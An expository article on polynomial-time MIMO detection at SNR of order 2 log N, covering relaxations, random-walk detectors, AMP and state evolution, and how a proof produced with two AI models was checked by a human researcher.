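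Ma, Su and colleagues (2009), in *The Equivalence of Semidefinite Relaxation MIMO Detectors for Higher-Order QAM*, note that the detector's bit-error rate is near-optimal in practice for the two simplest signal sets, BPSK (±1) and QPSK (two such bits per symbol). Jaldén and Ottersten proved in 2008 that it has the same diversity order as ML detection, meaning that when the number of antennas is fixed and the SNR rises without limit, its error probability falls at the same rate as that of ML detection. Other researchers bounded how far the rounded word's objective value can lie above the minimum. As Papailiopoulos points out, none of these results establishes exact recovery in the square Gaussian model at an SNR proportional to log N.

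One way to get such a guarantee is to show that the relaxation is tight, meaning that its solution is a genuine word and therefore the ML word. Lu, Liu and colleagues, and later Jiang, Liu and colleagues in *Tightness and Equivalence of Semidefinite Relaxations for MIMO Detection* (2021), give conditions on the channel and noise that ensure tightness for various relaxations.

In the square Gaussian model this route fails. Suppose the transmitter sends all +1s. By the duality theory of semidefinite programmes, the true word solves the relaxed problem only if the matrix

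(ρ/N)·HᵀH + √(ρ/N)·D

has no negative eigenvalues, where D is the diagonal matrix with the entries of Hᵀw. A square Gaussian channel nearly wipes out some direction v, with ‖v‖ = 1 and ‖Hv‖² of order 1/N. Along v, the first term contributes only about ρ/N². The second contributes a Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation about √(3ρ/N), which is far larger and is negative half the time. So on at least about half of all draws, the relaxation does not return the true word before rounding. Rounding may still recover it, but that would need a different proof.

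### Box relaxation

The box relaxation is simpler than semidefinite relaxation. It finds the best real values between −1 and 1 and then rounds them. Hu and Lu proved that it has a sharp threshold of 4 log N in a square system. The probability of recovering the whole word correctly tends to one if ρ/(4 log N) tends to a limit above 1, and to zero if the limit is below 1. Their proof covers SNRs up to order (log N)². The threshold is twice that of ML, so the detector needs 3 dB more power, and because the threshold is sharp, a better proof cannot reduce this gap.

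A rough argument explains the factor of two. At high SNR, the noise pushes about half of the estimated bits outwards, past their true values of +1 or −1. The walls of the box stop these bits at exactly the right value, so they cause no further interference. The other half move inwards and remain unknown real numbers. To separate a given bit from those N/2 unknowns, the receiver uses about N/2 of its N measurements, which halves the SNR available for that bit. ML detection avoids this loss because it compares only words whose bits are all +1 or −1.

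Near the threshold, Hu and Lu's formula puts the success probability at exp(−e^(−x)) when

ρ = 4 log N − 2 log log N − 2 log(4π) + 4x.

Each term is twice the corresponding term in the neighbour calculation for ML detection. At N = 1,024, the formula predicts 37% success at 12.7 dB and 95% at 14.9 dB. Hu and Lu checked their predictions with 10,000 trials per setting, and the Poisson law for the number of wrong bits was already accurate at N = 200.

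Extra receive antennas reduce the box relaxation's SNR penalty relative to ML detection. With δN measurements for N bits, the box relaxation needs ρ = 2 log N/(δ − 1/2), while the neighbour calculation for ML detection gives 2 log N/δ. The penalty falls from 3 dB at δ = 1 to 1.2 dB at δ = 2 and 0.6 dB at δ = 4. When δ is 1/2 or less, the box relaxation fails even without noise.

Papailiopoulos knows of no other earlier theorem that gives exact recovery in polynomial time at logarithmic SNR in this model. Two other lines of work guarantee exact answers, but under assumptions that this model doesn't satisfy. A power method that Huikang Liu and colleagues analysed in 2017 recovers the word in finitely many steps, but their theorem for random channels requires more than 320 times as many measurements as unknowns. Khan and Slock's 2003 algorithm finds the exact ML word in polynomial time if the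 rank of the channel stays fixed as the number of bits grows, but in a square Gaussian system the rank is N, which grows too.

### Random walks over words

A Markov chain Monte Carlo detector moves at random from word to word and returns the cheapest one it has visited. In the Gibbs sampler that Hansen, Hassibi and colleagues studied in 2009, each step takes one bit and redraws its value at random, with odds that favour the lower cost. In the long run the sampler visits each word x with a frequency proportional to

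exp(−f(x)/(2α²)).

The number α acts as a temperature. When it is low, the sampler behaves much like a bit-flipping search and gets stuck at the same local optima. When it is high, the sampler escapes them easily but spends almost no time at the best word.

The 2 log N scale appears here too. Flipping one bit of the true word changes the cost by about 4ρ plus a Gaussian term of typical size 4√ρ. Averaged over the noise, the neighbour's frequency relative to the true word is therefore

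exp(−2ρ(1/α² − 1/α⁴)).

The average ratio of a neighbour's frequency to the true word's is smallest at α² = 2, where it equals e^(−ρ/2). Summed over the N neighbours, the average ratio is then N·e^(−ρ/2), which equals 1 at ρ = 2 log N. At lower SNRs this sum grows as a power of N.

Hansen, Hassibi and colleagues developed this analysis, then Hassibi, Dimakis and Papailiopoulos developed it further in 2010, as did a longer article by Hassibi, Hansen and colleagues. According to Papailiopoulos, at a well-chosen temperature and an SNR on the 2 log N scale, the best word's long-run share shrinks no faster than a power of 1/N.

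How long a receiver must wait depends on the sampler's mixing time, the number of steps it needs before its position no longer depends much on where it started. At α² = 2 and ρ = 2 log N, the sampler accepts a typical wrong flip near the true word with probability about e^(−ρ), or 1/N². Crossing a barrier as high as one such flip therefore takes about N² attempts, which is practical, but a barrier ten times as high would take about N^20 attempts. Nobody has proved that the sampler mixes in polynomial time on square Gaussian channels.

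### CLuP and projected Jacobi

Two more recent papers have titles that come close to stating the new theorem. Stojnic (2019), in *Controlled Loosening-up (CLuP)*, set out to achieve exact ML performance in polynomial time. CLuP also works inside the box, but it looks for the longest vector whose cost stays below a chosen limit, rather than the vector with the lowest cost. The longest vectors in the box are its corners, which are the genuine words, so maximising length pushes the estimate towards a word. Each iteration maximises the overlap with the previous estimate under the same limits.

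In simulations, the method often converges within 10 iterations, each a simple quadratic-programming step, as Stojnic reports in *Starting CLuP with polytope relaxation* (2019). *Complexity analysis of the Controlled Loosening-up (CLuP) algorithm* (2019) studies how the estimate changes from one iteration to the next. The original paper identifies hard regimes in which the method needs reinforcement.

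In these papers, "exact ML performance" means matching the limiting bit-error rate of ML detection for large systems at a fixed SNR. This differs from exact recovery, since ML detection itself gets a constant fraction of bits wrong in that setting. Two detectors can also have the same limiting bit-error rate but return different words. According to Papailiopoulos, the CLuP analyses don't establish exact recovery when the SNR grows with N, or bound the total number of iterations exact recovery would take.

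*Achieving Maximum-likelihood Detection Performance with Square-order Complexity in Large Quasi-Symmetric MIMO Systems* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2023) proposes the projected-Jacobi detector, which needs less computation. A Jacobi step corrects all the bits at once. For each bit, the receiver takes the inner product of the residual with that bit's column, divides by *a* times the column's squared length, and adds the result to the current value. Projection then moves each value to the nearest allowed symbol. One iteration takes about N² operations, so the total would be of order N² if the number of iterations stayed bounded.

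A rough calculation shows why this can work. If k bits are currently wrong, the corrected value of each bit equals the true bit plus an error with variance about 4k/N from the other wrong bits and 1/ρ from the noise. The expected number of wrong bits after the step is then about

N·Q(1/√(4k/N + 1/ρ)).

At N = 1,024 and ρ = 2 log N, the rounded LMMSE estimate leaves about 36 wrong bits. Starting from 36, the number of wrong bits would fall to about 15, then 3, then 0.3.

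However, the calculation treats the remaining errors as independent of the channel, although they depend on it through the earlier steps. Approximate message passing adds a correction term for this dependence. Papailiopoulos notes that Liu, Ma and Tafazolli do not analyze the iteration dynamics, and that their key derivation assumes only one wrong symbol. Their results concern error rates at a fixed SNR, with no bound on the total number of iterations and no guarantee that whole words are decoded correctly at an SNR of order log N.

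### Likelihood-ascent search before 2026

Vardhan and colleagues trace the new detector's bit-flipping step to algorithms for restoring digital images with Hopfield networks, simple neural networks whose units switch between two states. Researchers later adapted these algorithms to separate users in code-division multiple access. In 1998 Yi Sun proposed the fastest-metric-descent rule for that problem, and the new detector uses the same selection rule. Sun later developed a family of likelihood-ascent search (LAS) detectors.

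In 2008 Vardhan and colleagues applied the method to large antenna systems, simulating up to 600 transmit and 600 receive antennas. At 20 dB with ±1 signals and 15 antennas on each side, adding the search to a plain matched filter cut the share of wrong bits from 7.5% to 0.7%. With 60 antennas on each side, the matched filter did no better, at 8%, but adding the search cut the error rate to 0.0009%.

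They also measured the SNR needed for one wrong bit in 1,000. It fell from about 25 dB with one antenna on each side to about 7 dB with 400, nearly the SNR that a single bit would need without interference or fading. A single bit needs 9.8 dB for the same error rate in the square Gaussian model, where the receiver gets one real measurement per bit instead of the two it got with these complex-valued channels.

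At one error per 1,000 bits, about a third of 400-bit words would still contain an error if errors were independent.

With 200 or more antennas on each side, the starting point made almost no difference to the final error rate. Vardhan and colleagues therefore suggested starting from the matched filter, which avoids a matrix inversion. The new proof does not cover that choice. In the square Gaussian model, the matched filter gets about 16% of bits wrong however large N and the SNR become, so for very large N its output lies outside the controlled ball.

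Mohammed and colleagues simulated the version that starts from the LMMSE estimate and takes the steepest step. They used 4-QAM signals, which carry two bits per antenna, and measured the SNR needed for a bit-error rate of 1 in 1,000. With hundreds of antennas, this SNR was close to what a symbol sent alone would need. They used the performance of a symbol sent alone as a bound on the best possible performance, because simulating ML detection at those sizes would have taken far too long. Below about 10 antennas, performance got worse as they added more, and they had no theoretical explanation for this.

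### The gap in the 2008 analysis

Mohammed and colleagues also stated a theorem that the error probability of the LAS detector converges to that of ML detection as the number of antennas grows, for both whole words and single bits. If the proof were complete, it would have settled much of the question in 2008.

Their argument assumes that no single bit flip lowers the cost of a fixed word d. When two columns of the channel are perpendicular, flipping both corresponding bits changes the cost by exactly the sum of the two separate changes, so if neither flip lowers the cost alone, flipping both doesn't either. Random columns are nearly perpendicular, and the proof extends this reasoning by induction to larger sets of flips, up to all the bits. They conclude in Theorem 1 that, with probability tending to one, no set of flips lowers the cost, so d is the ML word.

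Theorem 2 then applies this conclusion to the word that the search returns, which seems to meet the condition because the search stops only when no single flip lowers the cost. But Theorem 1 covers only a word chosen before the channel and noise are drawn, and the search produces its output afterwards.

Suppose that for N = 64 each fixed wrong word had a one-in-a-billion chance of being a trap. There are 1.8×10^19 words, so a channel would still have about 18 billion traps on average. A search could therefore usually end in a trap even though each wrong word, taken separately, is almost certainly not one. Papailiopoulos identifies this gap and avoids it with bounds for every word in the controlled ball.

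The argument fails even though the columns of a random channel are typically nearly perpendicular. Any given wrong word is unlikely to be a trap, and columns that partly cancel are one cause of traps. Once we know that a wrong word has no helpful flip, we can no longer assume that its columns are typical.

The claim about whole words also means little at a fixed SNR. In the square Gaussian model, every detector's average block-error probability then tends to one, so even random guessing converges to ML detection in this sense. The comparison becomes informative only when the SNR grows with N, and Mohammed and colleagues did not analyse that case. They also did not bound the number of flips or show that the search stays near the true word.

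Their detector may still perform well, and the new theorem proves that a close variant does. The detector's general plan of making a rough estimate and then correcting it locally was also familiar from proofs of exact recovery in other problems, such as finding communities in random networks.

### The detectors compared

Below its threshold, each detector still returns a word, but with no indication of whether it is correct. The table covers the square Gaussian model, and "none" means that no theorem establishes exact recovery in polynomial time at an SNR of order log N.

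| Detector | Cost | Proven SNR for exact recovery | What it returns below the threshold, or without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive ML search | 2^N candidates | 2 log N | The most likely word |
| Sphere decoding | On average at least 2^(N/(4ρ+2)) − 1 partial words | 2 log N | The most likely word |
| Semidefinite relaxation | Polynomial | None | A rounded word, which is the ML word if the relaxation is tight |
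| Box relaxation | Polynomial | 4 log N | A rounded word, with about N·Q(√(ρ/2)) wrong bits at high SNR |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | No polynomial bound on the number of steps | None | The cheapest word visited |
| CLuP | Often 10 iterations or fewer in simulations, with no proven bound | None | A rounded word |
| Projected Jacobi | About N² per iteration, with no proven bound on iterations | None | The word at the last iteration |
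| Earlier LAS detectors | About N³ on average in simulations | None | A word that no single flip improves |
| LMMSE with steepest single-bit descent | O(N³) | 2 log N | A word that no flip improves by 1/N or more, or the word at the flip limit |

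## What approximate message passing had already predicted

That comparison omits approximate message passing (AMP), a well-known fast iterative detector whose theory had pointed to the 2 log N threshold well before 2026. For large Gaussian systems at a fixed SNR, an exact formula gives AMP's average error. Substituting an SNR that grows with N into that formula gives the right threshold, including the −log log N correction. Some of what the new theorem establishes was therefore expected.

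### One iteration of AMP

Dividing the received signal by √ρ puts the model in the form that the AMP literature uses:

ỹ = Ax* + noise of variance 1/ρ, with A = H/√N.

The receiver keeps a vector v of soft estimates between −1 and +1, all zero at the start, and a residual z, which starts as ỹ. It then repeats three steps.

1. Compute r = v + Aᵀz, which gives a noisy estimate of every bit.
2. Replace each vᵢ with tanh(s·rᵢ), where s is the current output SNR, meaning that the errors in r have variance 1/s.
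3. Replace z with ỹ − Av + c·z, where the z on the right is the old residual and c = (s/N)·Σ(1 − vᵢ²).

Step 1 is nearly the same as a step of the projected-Jacobi detector, which then rounds each value to the nearest symbol. AMP instead applies the function tanh(s·r), which is the average value of a ±1 bit given r if the error in r is Gaussian. With s = 3, an entry of 1 becomes 0.995 and an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.54. Clear bits are almost rounded, while uncertain ones stay well short of ±1 and so add less error to the next iteration if their sign is wrong.

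The term c·z in step 3 corrects for feedback. The estimates in v already depend on the channel, so using the same channel again to compute the next r would feed part of each bit's earlier estimate back to that bit. The correction cancels this feedback on average, and the errors in r then behave like fresh Gaussian noise.

Researchers took decades to get this term right. In slides for a conference talk, the physicist Lenka Zdeborová traces a general form of AMP to equations that Thouless, Anderson and Palmer published in 1977 for a model of disordered magnets. Researchers who turned those equations into an iterative algorithm used values from the wrong iteration in some terms, and the algorithm failed to converge. Erwin Bolthausen corrected this around 2008 and proved a formula for the errors of the corrected iteration. In 2009, Donoho, Maleki and Montanari introduced AMP for compressed sensing,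 the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements.

### State evolution

The formula is called state evolution. It replaces the N-dimensional system with a single bit sent over a channel with Gaussian noise, and tracks how noisy that channel is from one iteration to the next. If the output SNR is s, the squared error per bit after the tanh step is

m(s) = 1 − E[tanh(s + √s·Z)],

where Z is a standard Gaussian number. In the next iteration, each bit sees this remaining error as interference, on top of the original noise of variance 1/ρ. The new output SNR is therefore

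1/(m(s) + 1/ρ).

The LMMSE estimate satisfies the same relation with m(s) = 1/(1 + s), the error of the best linear estimate of a single bit. That error shrinks slowly as s grows, so the output SNR of LMMSE is only about √ρ. With tanh, the error shrinks roughly like e^(−s/2), so the interference almost disappears once most bits are fairly certain.

The table applies the recursion at N = 1,024 and ρ = 2 log N = 13.9.

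| Iteration | Output SNR | Wrong bits if rounded | Expected number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 16.7% | 171 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 8.8% | 90 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 4.0% | 41 |
| 4 | 5.18 | 1.1% | 12 |
| 5 | 9.36 | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 13.24 | 0.014% | 0.14 |
| 7 | 13.78 | 0.010% | 0.11 |
| A bit sent alone | 13.86 | 0.010% | 0.10 |

AMP's first iteration is the matched filter. By the third iteration, AMP is nearly as accurate as LMMSE, which gets about 3.6% of the bits wrong here. By the seventh, each bit is almost as reliable as if the transmitter had sent it alone. Each iteration is mainly two matrix-vector multiplications, so it takes about N² operations.

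For large ρ, the recursion settles at an output SNR very close to ρ, and the predicted bit-error rate is about Q(√ρ). Setting the expected number of wrong bits, N·Q(√ρ), equal to 1 gives

ρ = 2 log N − log log N + O(1),

the same result as counting the one-bit neighbours that beat the true word. The two calculations agree because both describe a single uncertain bit when all the others are settled.

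### Replica calculations and what researchers have proved

Physicists had reached similar formulas with the replica method. *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* (Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, 2021) introduces it as a tool for optimisation problems with random data. For MIMO detection, the method starts from the sum of exp(−f(x)/2) over all 2^N words. The average logarithm of this sum determines how much information the received signal carries about the transmitted word. That average is hard to compute, but the average of the sum's n-th power is easier, because for a whole number n it describes n copies, or replicas, of the system that share one channel. The method computes this second average for whole n, assumes the result also holds for fractions, and lets n go to zero. The simplest version, called replica-symmetric, also assumes that every pair of copies is equally similar.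 Neither assumption is rigorous in general. The lecture notes *Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning* (2023) derive both the replica-symmetric description and AMP from belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities between variables.

For Gaussian channels, mathematicians have since confirmed the main predictions. In *The Replica-Symmetric Prediction for Random Linear Estimation with Gaussian Matrices is Exact*, Reeves and Pfister solved a problem that had been open for more than ten years. They proved, under mild technical conditions, that the mutual information (how much the received signal reveals) and the smallest average squared error that any estimator can achieve both tend to their replica values. A 2020 theorem by Barbier, Macris, Dia and Krzakala covers discrete signals such as ±1 bits and shows that AMP achieves this smallest error outside a "hard phase". Papailiopoulos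 notes that the theorem requires a certain function from the replica calculation to have at most three stationary points.

In a hard phase, the state-evolution recursion has several fixed points, and AMP converges to one with a larger error than the best possible. The square model with ±1 bits does not appear to have such a phase, since solving the recursion numerically gives a single fixed point at every SNR. So at any fixed SNR, AMP, a fast algorithm, already matched the best achievable squared error in the limit.

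LAMA, a 2018 version of AMP for large MIMO systems, applied this theory to receivers. Its analysis gives the exact symbol-error rate in the large-system limit and identifies conditions under which the detector is individually optimal, meaning that no other detector gets fewer symbols wrong on average.

### The case that the answer was already known

量子位's report of 9 August 2026 listed AMP and methods from statistical physics among the approaches that fell short, because nobody had proved that any of them reached 2 log N. The report is accurate about proofs but omits the AMP prediction. The same day, Florent Krzakala, one of the four who proved the 2020 theorem, posted an article on X titled "MIMO, AMP, replicas, and what AI may really have changed". Papailiopoulos cites it as a discussion of the AMP prediction and how it relates to recovering whole words. He also thanks Krzakala, Andrea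 Montanari and Zdeborová for public comments that sharpened his comparison with AMP, the proven replica formulas and a related problem called ℤ₂ synchronization.

There is a good argument that specialists already had the answer. The formula for AMP gives the threshold and its first correction. AMP runs in polynomial time, and at fixed SNR no slower method achieves a lower squared error. Anyone who trusted the formula at growing SNR would have expected fast detectors to work down to 2 log N. The paper accepts much of this, calling the AMP picture "genuine prior understanding, not merely a formal analogy".

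The box relaxation also provides some reason to trust such predictions, since its error formula at fixed SNR gave the right threshold. But Hu and Lu still needed a separate proof, and one is needed here too, for two reasons.

### The order of the limits

The theorems on state evolution hold ρ and the number of iterations fixed as N grows. Exact recovery needs an SNR of about 2 log N, which grows with N, so no fixed ρ describes it.

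A limit theorem for fixed ρ does not rule out an error term that becomes large when ρ grows with N. Suppose, for example, a theorem guaranteed that the true bit-error rate differs from the formula by at most e^ρ/N. For any fixed ρ, this bound tends to zero as N grows, so the formula is exact in the limit. At ρ = 2 log N, however, e^ρ is N², so the bound equals N, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

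The number of iterations raises the same problem. Even without noise, state evolution predicts that 1.3% of bits are still wrong after three iterations and about 2 in 10 million after four. Any fixed number of iterations leaves a positive error rate, which means many wrong bits when N is large enough, so the number of iterations has to grow with N. A proof about the limit of large N has to account for this, but it hardly matters in practice, because without noise the fifth iteration brings the error rate below anything relevant to a real system.

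### An average cannot count to one

Even if the formula held at growing SNR, a theorem that the fraction of wrong bits tends to zero would not show that the whole word is correct, because the fraction also tends to zero when the word has one wrong bit or √N of them. For a million bits at ρ = 2 log N, the formula predicts a bit error rate of about 7 in 100 million, and proving that whole words are correct requires controlling the rate at that scale.

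The proven results on squared error have the same limitation, because one wrong bit adds only about 4/N to the squared error per bit, which goes to zero as N grows.

### What a proof through AMP would need

The direct way to prove exact recovery with AMP would be a union bound over the bits, which works only if the bit-error rate shrinks faster than 1/N. According to Papailiopoulos, this would require error estimates that hold when the SNR varies with N, tail bounds for all bits at the 1/N scale, and control of the iterations if their number grows with N.

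The tail bounds are demanding because they depend strongly on the variance of the error. If the variance were a fraction ε larger than state evolution predicts, the expected number of wrong bits at ρ = 2 log N would rise by a factor of about N^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 4 for a million bits, and it grows without limit as N increases. To keep it bounded, ε would have to shrink roughly like 1/log N, much as the bounds on column lengths had to tighten near the true word in the proof for bit flipping.

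Bao, Han and Xu (2025) developed a theory of AMP's estimate of each individual bit at finite N. Papailiopoulos considers it a plausible basis for a proof that uses AMP, but he knows of no published argument that extends the theory to ρ = 2 log N. GPT-5.6's first proof attempt also used AMP.

AMP could more easily replace the LMMSE estimate as the detector's first step. The receiver can add noise to lower the SNR to a fixed level, say 20, where the existing theorems apply and AMP gets only about four bits per million wrong. The bounds used in the outer region also hold for a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of N, up to about 0.09%, so bit flipping could start from AMP's estimate and finish in polynomial time. The new proof would still be needed to show that the last few wrong bits are corrected, which the average-error theory cannot do.

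### The same problem under other names

The model appears in several fields, so an earlier theorem might have settled the question without mentioning antennas. Papailiopoulos goes through the closest candidates. He claims the recovery guarantee as new but disclaims novelty for the following:

- **The model and its other interpretations.** The same equation describes N users who share a channel in code-division multiple access, and the words of a random Gaussian code. Replacing every −1 with 0 turns it into a regression problem, in which the receiver has to find which of N variables affect the measurements.
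- **A statistic from random-matrix theory.** Take combinations of the rows of H that are perpendicular to the received signal y. Given y, they vary less in the direction of the true word than in any other, by a factor of 1 + ρ in variance. This could reveal the word up to an overall sign, but the reduction to this statistic may lose information.
- **The predicted threshold.** The 2 log N scale follows from AMP and replica calculations, and earlier work on ML detection had already identified it as sufficient.
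- **The detector.** Both bit flipping and the general plan of a rough estimate followed by local corrections are older.

Several results in these fields come close but do not cover this case. Liu, Hsieh and Venkataramanan (2024) analysed AMP for many-user systems that include exactly this model, but they studied error rates at fixed parameters. Gao and Zhang (2022) gave an iterative method for the regression version that requires the share of active variables to stay below half. This excludes words with equal numbers of +1s and −1s, which have exactly half their variables active. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2021) recover dense vectors exactly with an algebraic lattice method, but with N measurements their theorem tolerates only exponentially small noise.

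ℤ₂ synchronization is closer in spirit to MIMO detection. The task is to recover N signs from noisy measurements of their pairwise products, and researchers have proved that polynomial-time methods reach sharp thresholds for getting every sign right. They have also analyzed AMP for this problem at finite sizes. The theorems do not carry over directly, because a MIMO receiver observes weighted sums of the signs through a known channel. Even after matched filtering, the channel makes the noise correlated, whereas the standard synchronization model has independent noise on each pair.

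## How the AI models found the proof and how it was checked

Papailiopoulos first worked on this detection problem in 2009 as a first-year doctoral student, when he tried a randomised detector. In 2026 he gave the problem to two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By his account, which 量子位 relayed on 9 August, seven days later he had a proof that he could check line by line.

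### Who did what

According to a footnote on the paper's first page, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 proved the results and wrote the first draft. Papailiopoulos posed the problem, directed several rounds of simplification, verified all the mathematical arguments and edited the text. He is the sole author and takes full responsibility for the content.

A University of Wisconsin-Madison press summary, *US Professor Uses AI To Solve Wireless Problem That Stumped Researchers*, attributes the work to researchers at the university led by Papailiopoulos and says the models developed and verified "possible solutions". The footnote, by contrast, mentions no team and credits the models with the proof and Papailiopoulos with the verification.

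The models wrote a proof about an old detector, and the detector itself contains no AI. Sakthivel (2026), in *US Professor Uses AI to Solve 25-Year-Old Wireless Problem*, confuses the proof with the detector by writing that the models could explore the most promising possibilities instead of checking every signal combination.

Posing the problem took some expertise because the models needed a precise target. Papailiopoulos knew from his doctoral work that ML detection succeeds at an SNR of about 2 log N, so he could ask for a fast detector that works at exactly that level. According to Sakthivel, Papailiopoulos said on X that the breakthrough came from asking a question few researchers were still pursuing.

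### Two routes to the same claim

量子位 reports that both models soon produced what they presented as complete proofs of exact recovery at 2 log N. GPT-5.6's proof was for approximate message passing (AMP), while Claude Fable 5's was for the rounded LMMSE estimate followed by bit flips, the detector in the final theorem.

Papailiopoulos chose the second proof, which uses bit flipping. AMP was the more obvious choice for a specialist in its theory, which had already predicted the threshold, but Papailiopoulos had never mastered the methods for analysing it. A proof through AMP has to control the error of every bit while the SNR grows with N, and he would have had to judge whether GPT-5.6 had done that. The bit-flipping proof relies mainly on the lengths of sums of Gaussian vectors and on counting sets, which are easier to check by hand.

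It remains unclear whether GPT-5.6's first proof was sound.

Claude Fable 5's proof had gaps, and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.6 look for and repair them. There is no public description of the gaps, so it is unclear whether one was the same as in the 2008 analysis of nearly the same detector, where Mohammed and colleagues applied a bound for a fixed word to a word that the search had selected. A model trained on the existing literature could easily have repeated that step.

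### Simplifying without losing the constant

量子位 calls the repaired proof a "wall of symbols". Variables referred to other variables, which referred to still more, and the argument relied on tools from matrix analysis that Papailiopoulos did not understand. He spent the next few days having the two models simplify each other's arguments. They could change anything as long as he could follow the result and the threshold stayed at 2 log N.

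The proof uses crude estimates for words far from the true one and much sharper estimates for words close to it. The easiest simplification would be to use the crude estimates everywhere, which would remove the most delicate part of the argument, but the condition on the threshold ruled this out. The crude bound on the chance that the noise is too large for a given set of k wrong bits is 2e^(−ρk/160), and there are up to N^k/k! such sets, so the union bound works for all k only if ρ is above 160 log N.

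That shorter proof would still give a polynomial-time detector at an SNR proportional to log N. But it would guarantee recovery only at 160 log N, which is 80 times (19 dB above) the power that ML detection needs, and the box relaxation already had a guarantee at 4 log N. Better constants would lower the 160, but estimates with a fixed percentage of error cannot reduce it to 2.

Other parts of the proof still work with looser bounds, and the September version takes advantage of this. In the LMMSE step, for instance, Papailiopoulos uses a looser error bound than random-matrix theory predicts, because a few elementary inequalities are enough to prove it.

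Before the proof begins, the paper lists seven standard tools, including Markov's inequality, the union bound and bounds on Gaussian tails. A reader can check each later step against a named result.

Papailiopoulos also takes care to avoid the earlier dense notation. In one place, he names an event in words, "all coarse channel bounds hold", where most papers would use a letter. He also explains what "for all sufficiently large N" means and points out that the logarithm of the number of sets is the logarithm of an integer. Research papers rarely explain such things. These passages may have started as answers to questions he asked the models while checking the proof, but that is a guess.

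### Why he did not use Lean

According to 量子位, Papailiopoulos decided against using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, because he does not know it. A person or a model would first have had to translate the proof into Lean, and he would not have been able to tell if the translation was wrong.

A small change in a formal statement can make it trivially true while it still looks right. Suppose the theorem said that for every SNR ρ and every tolerance, there is a size beyond which the detector fails with probability below the tolerance, provided that ρ ≥ 2 log N. This is true of any detector, even one that guesses, because ρ is fixed before the size. If ρ is 20, for example, the condition ρ ≥ 2 log N holds only up to N = 22,026, so beyond that size the statement places no requirement on the detector. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of this version. The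 actual theorem fixes the size first and then covers every ρ ≥ 2 log N.

But this danger is limited to the definitions and the theorem statement. Once those are right, Lean checks the remaining steps however they were written, so a person has to read only a small part of the formal text. A colleague who knows Lean could have read that part for him. His reason explains why he preferred to rely on his own reading, but it is a weak argument against also having a formal proof.

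Lean would be particularly good at catching the kind of mistake made in the 2008 analysis, which applied a bound for each fixed word to the word that the search returns. Readers can easily miss this step because the wording is the same in both cases. The returned word depends on the channel and noise, so the bound does not apply to it, and the step would not pass Lean's check.

Papailiopoulos instead worked through the whole argument himself. It helped that he had rejected every version he could not follow. He also checked the meaning of the theorem, which Lean cannot do.

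### What other researchers contributed

A manuscript already existed when Papailiopoulos announced the result in August, and 量子位's description of it contains the main results of the September version.

量子位's account differs from the September version in two details. In 量子位's account, the guaranteed decrease in cost per flip does not shrink to zero as N grows, but in the September version it does at ρ = 2 log N. The search 量子位 describes also lacks the 1/N cutoff and the limit on the number of flips. Either the outlet simplified these points or Papailiopoulos revised them.

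The acknowledgements in the September version show what other people contributed, although they mostly give no dates. Much of it concerned how the theorem relates to earlier work:

- Montanari, Krzakala and Zdeborová made the public comments on AMP and related theory. The paper cites Krzakala's article of 9 August twice, so at least those passages took their present form after the announcement.
- Mahdi Soltanolkotabi discussed AMP with Papailiopoulos, as well as the difference between a guarantee for each fixed signal and one for all signals at once. The September version warns readers not to confuse the two.
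- Christos Thrampoulidis, who had helped derive the error rate of the box relaxation, discussed that detector and the related literature.
- David Tse, co-author of a standard textbook on wireless communication, gave historical perspective and emphasised that the theorem concerns uncoded bits.
- Babak Hassibi, whose sphere-decoding analysis with Haris Vikalo had raised hopes of fast ML detection in 2001, asked about extensions and about the random-walk detectors.

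Nadler contributed the random-matrix prediction for the LMMSE error. Papailiopoulos added it as a remark and kept the elementary argument, so the theorem doesn't depend on the prediction.

The comments on AMP probably did the most to change how new the result looks. They came from specialists in the theory that Papailiopoulos had avoided when he chose between the two proofs.

Jy-yong Sohn read an early draft, but the acknowledgements do not credit anyone with finding an error. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a correction or a Lean version of the proof.

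### What the record leaves open

In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts argues that most statements about AI use in mathematics papers give too little detail. Naming the model that proved a lemma is, in her words, "distributing credit, not a description of methods". She wants a full methods section, perhaps a page long, because mathematicians can learn from work done with a language model only if they also learn how the model was used.

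The footnote in Papailiopoulos's paper is more informative than the kind she criticises because it also lists what he did himself, but it is still far too short by her standard. It omits the prompts, the number of failed attempts and the changes made in each round of simplification. It also credits the two models jointly, so we cannot tell which of them proved that ML detection fails below the threshold.

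None of this affects whether the theorem is true, because readers can check the proof without knowing who wrote each line, but it does limit what we can learn about the models. Claude Fable 5 found the approach used in the final proof and GPT-5.6 repaired it, but either model might have managed both tasks if the expert had asked. It is also unclear how far someone without his training would have got. The models produced their first proofs quickly, and most of the reported effort went into turning one of them into a proof that this particular expert could verify.

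## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

The theorem shows that the two-step detector and ML detection have the same threshold to first order. It does not show that they return the same word on every draw of the channel and noise, or that they fail equally often.

### What "matching maximum likelihood" means

At an SNR of 2 log N or more, each detector returns the true word with probability tending to one, so the two agree with probability tending to one. ML detection fails no more often than the two-step detector, so the probability that they disagree is at most twice the two-step detector's failure probability.

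On a single draw, either detector can be right while the other is wrong. Take N = 2, ρ = 2 and

H = [[3, −2], [0, 0.5]].

The transmitter sends (+1, +1), the noise is (0, −2), and the receiver gets y = (1, −1.5). The LMMSE estimate is (−0.05, −0.58), which rounds to (−1, −1).

| Word | Cost |
|---|---|
| (+1, +1), the true word | 4 |
| (−1, −1), the starting word | 5 |
| (+1, −1) | 17 |
| (−1, +1) | 40 |

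ML detection returns the true word, but the two-step detector stays at (−1, −1) because either single flip would raise the cost. With this channel and noise, ML detection succeeds at every SNR above 1.28, while the two-step detector needs an SNR of at least 8, which is 8 dB higher.

If the transmitter had sent (−1, −1) and the noise had been (2, −1), the receiver would have got the same y. The two-step detector would then have been right and ML detection wrong. ML detection still makes the better choice, because for this y the word (+1, +1) is about 1.65 times as probable as (−1, −1). Papailiopoulos therefore says he is comparing the detectors' risks, meaning their probabilities of failure, rather than individual outcomes.

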